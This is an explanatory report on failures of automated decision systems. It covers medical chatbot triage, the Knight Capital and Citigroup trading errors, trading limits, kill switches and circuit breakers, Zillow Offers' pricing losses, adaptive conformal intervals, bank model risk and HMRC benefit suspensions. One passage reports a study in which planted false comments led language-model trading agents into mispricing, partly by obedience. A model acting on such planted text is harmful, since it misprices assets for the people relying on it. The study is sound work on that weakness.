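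OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in a thousand made an unnecessary emergency visit as a result, that would be 230,000 visits a week. Users who repeatedly get needless warnings may also start to ignore them, as clinicians do with alarms.

A service can reduce the burden of cautious advice by offering an option between staying home and going to the emergency department, such as a same-day clinic or a nurse's phone call. It can also reduce both overestimates and underestimates of urgency by getting more information before giving advice. In Hua and colleagues' public test cases, models with the short instruction chose the right action 58% of the time across all stages and 74% once they had the patient's full story. Part of that gain may reflect a different mix of cases at the final stage, but asking about breathing or chest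 pain takes seconds and may prevent a wrong referral that can take up a patient's night.

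## Automated trading, its limits, kill switches and halts

Trading failures should be easier to stop than a chatbot's bad advice, because a firm can see within moments what its program has bought and sold. If a chatbot tells someone to wait during an emergency, nobody may ever learn of it. Knight Capital, a large US broker, still let a faulty program send unwanted orders for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million.

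The program followed fixed instructions and used no machine learning, and the trouble began with an incomplete software update. The case matters for AI because a trading model's orders also pass through ordinary software on their way to an exchange, and because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) documented it in unusual detail.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes Knight Capital's SMARS program, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares as they traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which would no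 longer stop sending orders when a customer's order was complete.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from all eight SMARS servers. A technician missed one server. Nobody noticed, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work.

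The programme opened on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS.

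Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Rolling back a bad update is common, but here the previous version contained Power Peg, so new orders carrying the flag activated it on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 small customer orders had led to 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which meant it would have to buy back shares it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

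### The controls Knight lacked

Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check would have caught the fault almost immediately, because Power Peg was trading more shares than customers had asked for.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate over the 45 minutes, Knight passed the limit within the first second. At a hundredth of that rate, Knight would have passed it in less than a minute and a half.

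Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing positions came from. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and its engineers searched for the fault while the program was still trading. Disconnecting SMARS first would have given them time to investigate.

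Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live prices on the Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send bad orders.

US law already required better controls. The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

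### Hard and soft limits at Citigroup

A *hard limit* blocks an order, and the trader can't override it. A *soft limit* produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. An error at Citigroup's London trading business on 2 May 2022 tested both kinds. A person made the mistake, but an algorithm carried out the order.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,000, so the system built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

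A missing price then hid the mistake. One field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, but its data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million units, this gave −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader intended. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

The system then displayed 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader dismissed all the soft ones without scrolling down. One of them concerned the total value of the basket, but because of the missing price it showed only a message that the value could not be found. A final window did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

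| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The damage could have been much worse, but the algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the whole day, which gave the trader about 14 minutes to find the mistake.

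The staff responsible for live monitoring didn't find the problem. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, its staff phoned colleagues and checked the news to find out why. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates the financial soundness of UK banks, says a separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

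Citigroup tightened its controls within two weeks:

| Control | On the day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on the value of a basket | None | $4 billion |
| Hard limit on the value of one order | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Hard limit on an order's size relative to the stock's average daily trading | None | 95% |
| Price move that suspends trading in a stock | 15% | 5% |

A limit on single orders is a poor substitute for a limit on the whole basket, because 349 orders that each stay within a $2 billion limit could total almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. The 15% setting dated from March 2020, when staff raised it from 5% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

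Soft limits are still useful because some mistaken orders are no larger than legitimate ones. If the trader had typed one zero too many and ordered $580 million, the new $4 billion limit would not have stopped it. A warning at $100 million could have, if it had appeared alone and stated the total. A firm could also require a colleague's approval for large orders. A missing price should block the order, since the system can't check the order's value without it.

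Hard limits also fail if the people they restrict can change them. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup's traders had changed a maximum-value setting in another system 985 times in about a year without the required approval. It also criticised the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them.

Article 17 of the EU directive MiFID II, the European counterpart of the US market access rule, requires firms that trade by algorithm to set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. The UK has kept similar rules since leaving the EU, and its two financial regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million for breaching these and other requirements.

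### Layers of protection

Controls inside one firm can fail together, as they did at Knight, so exchanges add their own.

| Layer | What it measures | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Order check | The price and size of each order, and possible duplicates | Blocks the order |
| Position or loss limit | What the firm holds, has on order and has lost | Blocks orders that would add risk |
| Kill switch | Any sign of a serious malfunction | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones |
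| Price band | One stock's price against its recent average | Prevents trades outside the band and may pause the stock |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The fall in a broad share index since the previous close | Halts all share trading |

Position limits have to include orders that have not yet traded. If a firm with a $10 million limit holds $8 million of shares and has another $5 million on order, it will hold $13 million if the order fills. Knight's position limits left out such orders.

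A kill switch is for when a firm no longer trusts its trading program. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their waiting orders immediately. The switch should work even when the program has frozen. The Citigroup trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket, more than three minutes after first seeing that something was wrong.

Price bands protect individual stocks. In the US, the band for most large companies extends 5% above and below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. In March 2020, more than 28% of the stocks on the two main US exchanges had such a pause, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

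Market-wide circuit breakers halt US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

These thresholds have repeatedly gone out of date. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) describes how exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The original trigger was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, which was then about 12%. Share prices rose, and by 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5%. Exchanges later switched to percentages, with the first halt at 10%. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the market fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering that halt. The SEC approved the present levels in 2012.

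Many software errors would not trigger a halt even at the present levels. The fall that coincided with Citigroup's sales was just over 4%. Knight sold almost as much as it bought, so its orders would barely have moved an index even though they distorted the prices of individual stocks.

### Do halts calm markets or hasten selling?

A halt gives people time to find errors and absorb news. But traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

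*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of how an approaching trading halt can encourage selling. An investor who still holds shares when trading halts can't respond to further news, so holding them becomes riskier as the price nears the threshold. Some investors sell, and the price has to fall far enough to attract buyers who will accept the risk of being unable to sell. That fall brings the halt closer and encourages more selling.

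The researchers then examined trading in S&P 500 futures (contracts that track the index) from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, prices became more volatile and further falls more likely as the market neared a threshold, which matches the model. But markets approach the threshold only on very bad days, when prices would swing widely anyway, so the data alone can't show how much of the volatility the circuit breaker caused.

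The clearest failure was in China, where a rule that took effect on 4 January 2016 paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule halted trading on its first day and again on 7 January, and China dropped it soon afterwards. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. Price limits on single stocks can also interact with market-wide halts. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, by one measure, the pull of a stock's upper price limit grew six-fold when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt, though only a small group of stocks hit that limit.

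The US evidence is more favourable but comes mainly from four halts, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts seemed to calm the market without harming it. Exchanges and trading firms made up the group, so it was partly judging its members' own rules. The SEC agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and done no apparent harm, but found the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading that day to compare with, and volatility usually falls after the opening anyway.

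The group also found no magnet effect, partly because the index kept falling after trading resumed rather than settling at 7%. That is weak evidence, since the magnet effect concerns selling before a halt. A more direct study by the exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after markets reopened, but that buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen hardest.

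Much of the disagreement may be explained by how long a halt lasts and how far its threshold is from normal price moves. In China, a further fall of only two percentage points after the first pause would close the market for the day. When the US first halted trading, in October 1997, the thresholds were similarly close together, at falls of about 4.5% and 7%, and the MWCB Working Group reports a view that this may have added to selling once trading resumed. Under the present US rules, investors near the first threshold risk being stuck for only 15 minutes, which gives them less reason to panic.

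A fixed percentage can still become too tight when volatility rises. In early February 2020, the S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7% a day, so a 7% fall was ten times the normal move. In the first week of March, the average was 3.3%, so a 7% fall was only about twice the normal move. Hui Chen told Vereckey that the market may have been "doing its job" in March 2020 and would probably have been fine without the halts. He recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as falling prices.

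### AI agents that trade alike

Each firm's own limits can't prevent a crash that many firms cause together. If 50 firms each have a $100 million limit and each sells $90 million of shares at the same time, the market has to absorb $4.5 billion of sales without any firm breaching its limit.

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could amplify market swings if they respond similarly to the same triggers (Breeden, 2026). She suggested that markets might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

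She described a future risk. Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she said this could change quickly. Three months earlier, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) had told a parliamentary committee that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system.

The Bank of England is studying the problem with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will have language models manage investments in a simulated market and compare their decisions with those of programs that follow simple rules. The aim is to find out what makes the models act alike and what reduces that similarity. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had no results.

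Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, have run simulations of this kind. They divide each agent's trades into a part that moves the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders are unrelated, they cancel out as more agents join. If they are correlated, some of the error stays however many agents there are. With N agents, an average correlation of ρ between their remainders and a variance of σ² for each, the variance of the average remainder is

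$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In a test of seven language models on 64 trading scenarios, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. At those values, the average of 100 agents has a variance of about 0.0101. If the agents were independent, it would be 0.0002, almost 50 times smaller.

More capable models behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. This result is tentative because the 21 pairs came from only seven models. The remainder includes sensible reactions to other information, such as price trends, so some of the similarity may not be error.

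Acting alike helped when the agents had good information. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one language model. The price stayed closer to the true value as the number of copies increased. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

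The false comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured obedience. The test also left out informed traders who could profit by betting against the error. The result shows that a shared source of false information can cause agents that otherwise trade well to fail, but not how likely this is in a real market.

A market-wide stop aimed only at faulty AI models would be hard to build. Exchanges would need to know which model generated each order, and an agent selling because of a false story may look much like a person selling because of a true one. Stopping all trading avoids this problem but also stops the traders who would correct the price.

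Many banks may not be able to stop even their own AI models. The 72% figure in Crosman (2026), *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, comes from a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks and so has an interest in showing that they need it. The figure also covers AI models in general, not only those used for trading.

### When stopping is itself risky

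A kill switch stops new trades but doesn't close the firm's existing positions. When Knight stopped SMARS, it still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions. Selling everything at once would have pushed prices against the firm, while waiting exposed it to losses if the market moved.

Stopping is especially dangerous halfway through a *hedge*, a trade meant to offset the risk of another. The Citigroup trader was hedging part of a client trade that had given the firm about $1.1 billion of exposure to share prices. A firm that held such a position at its own risk and could no longer hedge it would lose about $43 million if the market fell by 4%, nearly as much as Citigroup lost through the mistaken sale.

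A better kill switch has more than one setting. It lets the firm cancel waiting orders and block trades that add risk, while a person or a simple, separate program can still reduce its positions. This resembles the Simplex pattern, in which a simple backup takes over from a complex controller. The backup has to consider all the positions together, because some may offset others. Knight's $3.5 billion of purchases partly offset its $3.15 billion of short sales. Selling only the purchased shares would have cut its total positions by about half but left it with a $3.15 billion bet that prices would fall.

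Stopping can also hurt other traders. Many automated firms are *market makers*, which continuously offer to buy and sell. Suppose a stock trades at $100 and firms offer to buy 1,000 shares at $99.90, 1,000 at $99 and 1,000 at $90. Someone who sells 1,000 shares gets $99.90 each, but would get only $90 each if the firms behind the two best offers switched off their programs. In the flash crash of 2010, about 14% of US-listed securities fell by 10% or more from their price at 2:40 p.m., and some traded for a penny.

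If many firms set their AI agents to switch off at the same level of volatility, offers to buy could vanish just when sellers need them. Firms could reduce this risk by having agents trade smaller amounts as volatility rises, before they stop completely. Regulators could look across firms for clusters of similar triggers, which no single firm can see.

Halting trading also takes practice. US exchanges test the market-wide halt four times a year, yet about 5,000 options trades still went through after the halts of March 2020 began, and the exchanges had to cancel them. A firm can test its own kill switch outside trading hours by sending simulated orders through every connected system, pressing the switch and checking that no order gets out.

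## Zillow's home buying and price forecasts in a shifting market

A company that buys houses may wait months to learn whether it paid too much, whereas a trading firm can see its losses within moments. In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, started Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. Zillow decided to close the business in November 2021, when it expected to resell thousands of homes for less than it had paid.

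In its earnings call that month, Zillow (2021) said it had wanted to be a "market maker", earning its profit from handling many sales rather than betting on house prices. To do this, it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to keep its average result within 2 percentage points of breaking even.

### How forecasts became offers

Zillow Offers originally set its prices with an algorithm and input from pricing analysts, according to investors who later sued the company. Property experts in Seattle also vetted the offers, but Zillow scaled back this human review to make offers faster, BloombergQuint reported. In February 2021 the company announced a programme in which algorithms would generate the initial offer, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*.

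In early 2021 prices rose faster than Zillow's models had forecast, so its offers were too low to attract many sellers. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, told analysts that Zillow decided to buy faster even though its forecasting wasn't keeping up with prices. Price growth slowed sharply in the second half of the year, but prices didn't fall. In a November market report, Zillow (2021) put annual growth at a record 19.2%, although monthly growth was easing.

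| 2021 | What happened at Zillow Offers |
|---|---|
| April to June | Made an average profit of 5.76% on the homes it sold |
| July to September | Bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032 and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million |
| 18 October | Stopped signing new contracts, citing a lack of renovation capacity |
| 2 November | Decided to close, and expected an average loss of 5% to 7% on homes sold in the last quarter |

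The purchase and sale figures come from Michigan Public (2021). In November, Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it had agreed to buy, for a total of roughly $550 million. But the full-year write-down was $408 million, according to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report. A write-down depends on a forecast of selling prices, and the November forecast seems to have been too low. In a letter to shareholders, Zillow (2022) reported selling homes faster and on better terms than it had projected.

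### What is documented and what is disputed

The board blamed unpredictable prices, limited capacity and other operational problems, according to Zillow's *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice to investors. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told analysts that Zillow could fix its forecasts in most markets but could not reduce the amount of capital at risk, because it would have to become many times larger to make steady profits.

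The investors give a different account in their complaint. A court's summary of it, which Zillow (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court, describes Project Ketchup, a programme meant to help Zillow catch up with its rivals. The investors allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% and that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. If this is true, managers caused part of the overpayment by overriding the model.

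The question may never be resolved at trial. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal over whether investors could sue as a group (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the lawsuit (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*), though a court still has to approve the deal.

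The share of sellers who accepted Zillow's offers is unclear. An anonymous employee in southern California said "we were buying 74 percent of the homes" whose owners asked for an offer, according to Inman (2021). Barton put the figure at about 10% of serious sellers over the life of the business. Both figures could be right, since the employee may have been describing one region during a few hectic months.

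### A price trend that turns

Errors shared by many homes are more dangerous to a business like this than large errors on individual homes, which tend to cancel out if they are unrelated. Zillow's public estimate of home values, the Zestimate, had a median error of 7.26% for homes not listed for sale, though Zillow's actual offers could also draw on more information about each home. If the Zestimate's errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated, they average out to about 0.2% over 3,032 homes.

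A change in the price trend causes this kind of error. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 today and a model trained on recent months forecasts that prices will keep rising by 1.5% a month, but growth then slows to 0.5%.

| Time until resale | Forecast price | Actual price | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $418,300 | $406,000 | $12,200 (2.9%) |
| 6 months | $437,400 | $412,200 | $25,200 (5.8%) |

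Both shortfalls exceed Zillow's 2-point margin, even though the home gained value throughout. The second shortfall is twice the first. The renovation backlog therefore mattered, because homes waiting for builders were exposed to the forecasting error for longer.

A model that learns from past sales lags behind the market. It bids too low when price growth speeds up, so the company buys few homes and makes a good profit on them. Once the model has caught up, or managers have raised its offers by hand, it bids too high when growth slows. The company then owns far more homes, because more sellers accept high offers.

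Opendoor, Zillow's main rival, wrote down its homes by $573 million in the third quarter of 2022, a year after Zillow's loss. *One Year Later* (2022) found that the two companies' write-downs per home were nearly identical. This suggests that much of the risk comes from holding houses for months, whatever algorithm sets the price.

### Sellers accept the offers that are too high

The second problem is *adverse selection*. Homeowners know things about their homes that aren't in a model's data, so they tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low. Mind Matters (2021) gives the example of a neighbour with pit bulls and cars on blocks in the front yard.

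Suppose a company makes offers on 300 homes, each worth $400,000. A third of the offers are $20,000 too low, a third are right and a third are $20,000 too high, so the average offer is correct.

| Offer | Share accepted | Homes bought | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | 10% | 10 | −$200,000 |
| $400,000 | 30% | 30 | $0 |
| $420,000 | 80% | 80 | $1,600,000 |
| All offers | 40% | 120 | $1,400,000 |

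The company overpays by an average of $11,700 a home, or 2.9%, although its forecasts have no bias. A test of the model on all 300 homes would find nothing wrong.

Now suppose managers add $10,000 to every offer, and the shares accepted rise to 20%, 55% and 90%. The company buys 165 homes and overpays by $3.05 million. The higher offers bring in 45 more homes and raise the overpayment by $1.65 million, or about $36,700 per extra home. Part of that increase comes from paying $10,000 more to each seller who would have accepted the original offer.

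More accurate forecasts reduce adverse selection quickly. Let σ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the model's errors and τ that of the differences in how eager owners are to sell. If both follow bell curves and owners accept a share a of offers, the average error on the accepted offers is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\times\frac{\varphi(z)}{a},$$

where z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share a of the area above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. With σ at 5%, τ at 10% and one offer in ten accepted, the model overvalues the homes the company buys by an average of 3.9%. Halving σ reduces this to 1.1%. The company can subtract the expected amount from its offers, but fewer owners will then accept.

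Zillow did not list adverse selection among its reasons for closing the business. Adverse selection also can't easily explain the whole swing from profit to loss within two quarters, since homeowners had the same advantage in the spring, when Zillow was making money. Raising the offers would have made adverse selection worse, though.

A company can check which problem it has by tracking the homes it failed to buy, many of which later sell to someone else. If the model overvalued those homes as much as the ones the company bought, the likely cause is the price trend. If it overvalued mainly the homes the company bought, the cause is adverse selection.

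### Bidding less, not bidding and capping the total

A forecast can come with an interval, such as a range that should contain the resale price nine times in ten. A cautious company would bid the lower end of the range minus its costs. Suppose the forecast is $420,000 and the costs are $30,000:

| Interval | Lower end | Highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| ±2% | $411,600 | $381,600 |
| ±5% | $399,000 | $369,000 |
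| ±10% | $378,000 | $348,000 |

If owners could get about $390,000 elsewhere, a bid of $348,000 will appeal mainly to those in a great hurry or hiding a fault in the home. The company should then decline to bid, or defer to a person who can inspect the home. Orchard, a startup that lends against the value of people's homes, used automated valuation for about 70% of its process and left the rest to people, according to The Real Deal (2021). People also stepped in when there were too few comparable homes.

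Bidding cautiously on each home doesn't limit the total loss when one error affects every home, so the company also needs to cap its total exposure. If it can afford to lose $100 million and prices could plausibly end up 6% below forecast, it should hold at most $1.67 billion of homes, or about 4,300 at Zillow's average resale price for 2021. When Zillow decided to close its home-buying business, it owned 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy 8,200 more, according to Fortune (2021). At the same average price, those homes would have been worth about $7 billion, and a 6% shortfall would have lost about $420 million.

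The cap has to include signed contracts, just as a trading firm's limit has to include pending orders. After Zillow stopped signing contracts in October, it still expected its stock of homes to grow for the rest of the year as earlier purchases went through. It could have cancelled those contracts without a significant penalty, but planned to honour them despite the expected loss. Cancelling would have pushed part of the cost onto the sellers. Zillow's research found that nearly two-thirds of sellers are buying another home at the same time, and many would have been counting on the money.

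### Why intervals based on past sales fail

Conformal prediction, described earlier for medical diagnoses, can also produce price intervals. The company finds the margin that covers 90% of its forecast errors on past sales. If that margin is 4%, each new interval is the forecast plus or minus 4%. The guarantee that 90% of intervals will contain the sale price holds only if new sales resemble past ones.

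Suppose the past errors followed a bell curve, and a slowdown then leaves every forecast 5% too high on top of its usual error. The interval would contain the real price only about 34% of the time, and in almost every miss the home would sell for less than the lower end. The guarantee also fails under adverse selection, because the homes a company manages to buy differ from the past sales it used to measure the errors.

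### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to adjust the intervals as results arrive. The method widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Let α be the miss rate the company will accept and α_t the rate it uses to set interval number t. After each result,

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

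where err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 10% and γ at 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 points and a hit raises it by 0.5. Here are five sales after a slowdown, with each interval based on the same past errors as before:

| Sale | Working miss rate | Interval | Price compared with forecast | Result | Next working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
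| 1 | 10.0% | ±4.0% | 5% below | Miss | 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | ±4.7% | 3% below | Hit | 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | ±4.6% | 6% below | Miss | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | ±5.9% | 7% below | Miss | −3.0% |
| 5 | −3.0% | Unlimited | 6% below | Hit | −2.5% |

When the working rate is zero or below, the interval includes every possible price, so a company buying homes would not bid. The rate then rises above zero only after six more hits. The company can still collect results while it isn't bidding by comparing its forecasts with what other buyers pay.

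The method has a long-run guarantee that doesn't depend on how the market behaves. Adding up all the updates over T sales shows that the gap between the actual miss rate and α equals the total change in the working rate divided by γT. The working rate can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ, so

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

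In this example the right-hand side is 19/T, so the miss rate could still be 19 points from the target after 100 sales but must be within 1.9 points after 1,000.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it is an average over the whole stream of data. It does not apply to any particular home. A method that gave infinitely wide intervals for nine homes in ten and an empty interval for the tenth would meet it exactly. The guarantee also doesn't account for how much money each miss costs. A long calm period raises the working rate and narrows the intervals, so misses can bunch together when the market turns.

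Choosing γ is also difficult, because a small value makes the intervals adapt slowly and a large one makes them jump around. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) presents a version of the method that tunes γ as it runs.

Late results are a bigger obstacle for a company that buys homes. If a home takes three to six months to resell, the company could buy a whole quarter's homes, 9,680 in Zillow's case, before the first of them resold. It could detect a change in the price trend sooner by also forecasting prices one month ahead and checking those forecasts against all local sales. That check wouldn't detect adverse selection, which shows up only in the homes the company buys.

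### Banks' models in the pandemic

The pandemic also disrupted banks' models. In a Bank of England survey from August 2020, about 35% of banks reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The survey covered only 26 banks, but they held around 88% of UK bank assets (Thew, Gharbawi and Bholat, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*).

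Bholat and colleagues think the likely causes were large economic changes such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause or reduce payments. Banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well as machine-learning ones. The survey didn't measure how much accuracy the models lost or report credit and fraud models separately.

Credit and fraud models probably failed in different ways. A borrower who has lost a job but has permission to pause payments may show no missed payments, so a credit model can rate the loan as safe until the pause ends. Fraud models would have faced a sudden change in ordinary behaviour as people who rarely shopped online began to do so more often. A bank hears about wrongly blocked payments within days because customers complain, but it may not discover bad loans for years. Credit models are therefore closer to Zillow's position,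 because lenders make many decisions before the first results arrive.

In the meantime, a bank can monitor its model's inputs for drift, as a hospital can with a sepsis model. It can also lend less to the groups whose circumstances have changed most, although this would deny credit to some people who would have repaid.

### What US bank supervisors now advise

On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and to keep checking whether changes in customers, products or markets have made the model less reliable. If a model no longer performs as expected, the bank may need to rebuild it or apply an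 *overlay*, which is an adjustment to its outputs. A bank that has to use a model before validating it should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

Such guidance would not have applied to Zillow Offers, which was not a bank, but two of its points fit the case well. Banks should assess the combined risk of models that rely on the same assumptions, as thousands of house-price forecasts do when they share one trend. They should also have their models challenged by independent experts with enough standing to force changes. Those experts would have had an obvious reason to challenge the overlays that, according to Zillow's investors, raised offers across the board because of recent price growth.

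The guidance is not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies left out generative AI and AI agents, which they describe as new and rapidly evolving, and told banks to work out suitable controls themselves. The agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use these systems, according to KPMG (2026).

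## Benefit checks and what happens to people who are flagged

Zillow bore most of the loss when it overpaid for a house, but when a benefits agency wrongly suspects a claimant, its default action determines who bears the loss. Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. About 14,400 of them were entitled to the money.

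HMRC's scheme matched two databases by fixed rules, without machine learning. If an AI model had flagged the claimants instead, HMRC would still have had to decide what to check before acting on a flag and whether to keep paying in the meantime. The main account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

### How a flight record led to a suspension

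Child Benefit goes to 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after the first payment HMRC may not hear from a family again until the child turns 16. If the family emigrates and doesn't tell HMRC, the payments can continue for years.

In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, about using its travel data. HMRC would send the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office would look for the claimants in its passenger records and tell HMRC which of them seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC would then remove some cases. For each of the others, it would open an enquiry, suspend payments and ask for proof of residence. Claimants who didn't reply within a month would lose their entitlement.

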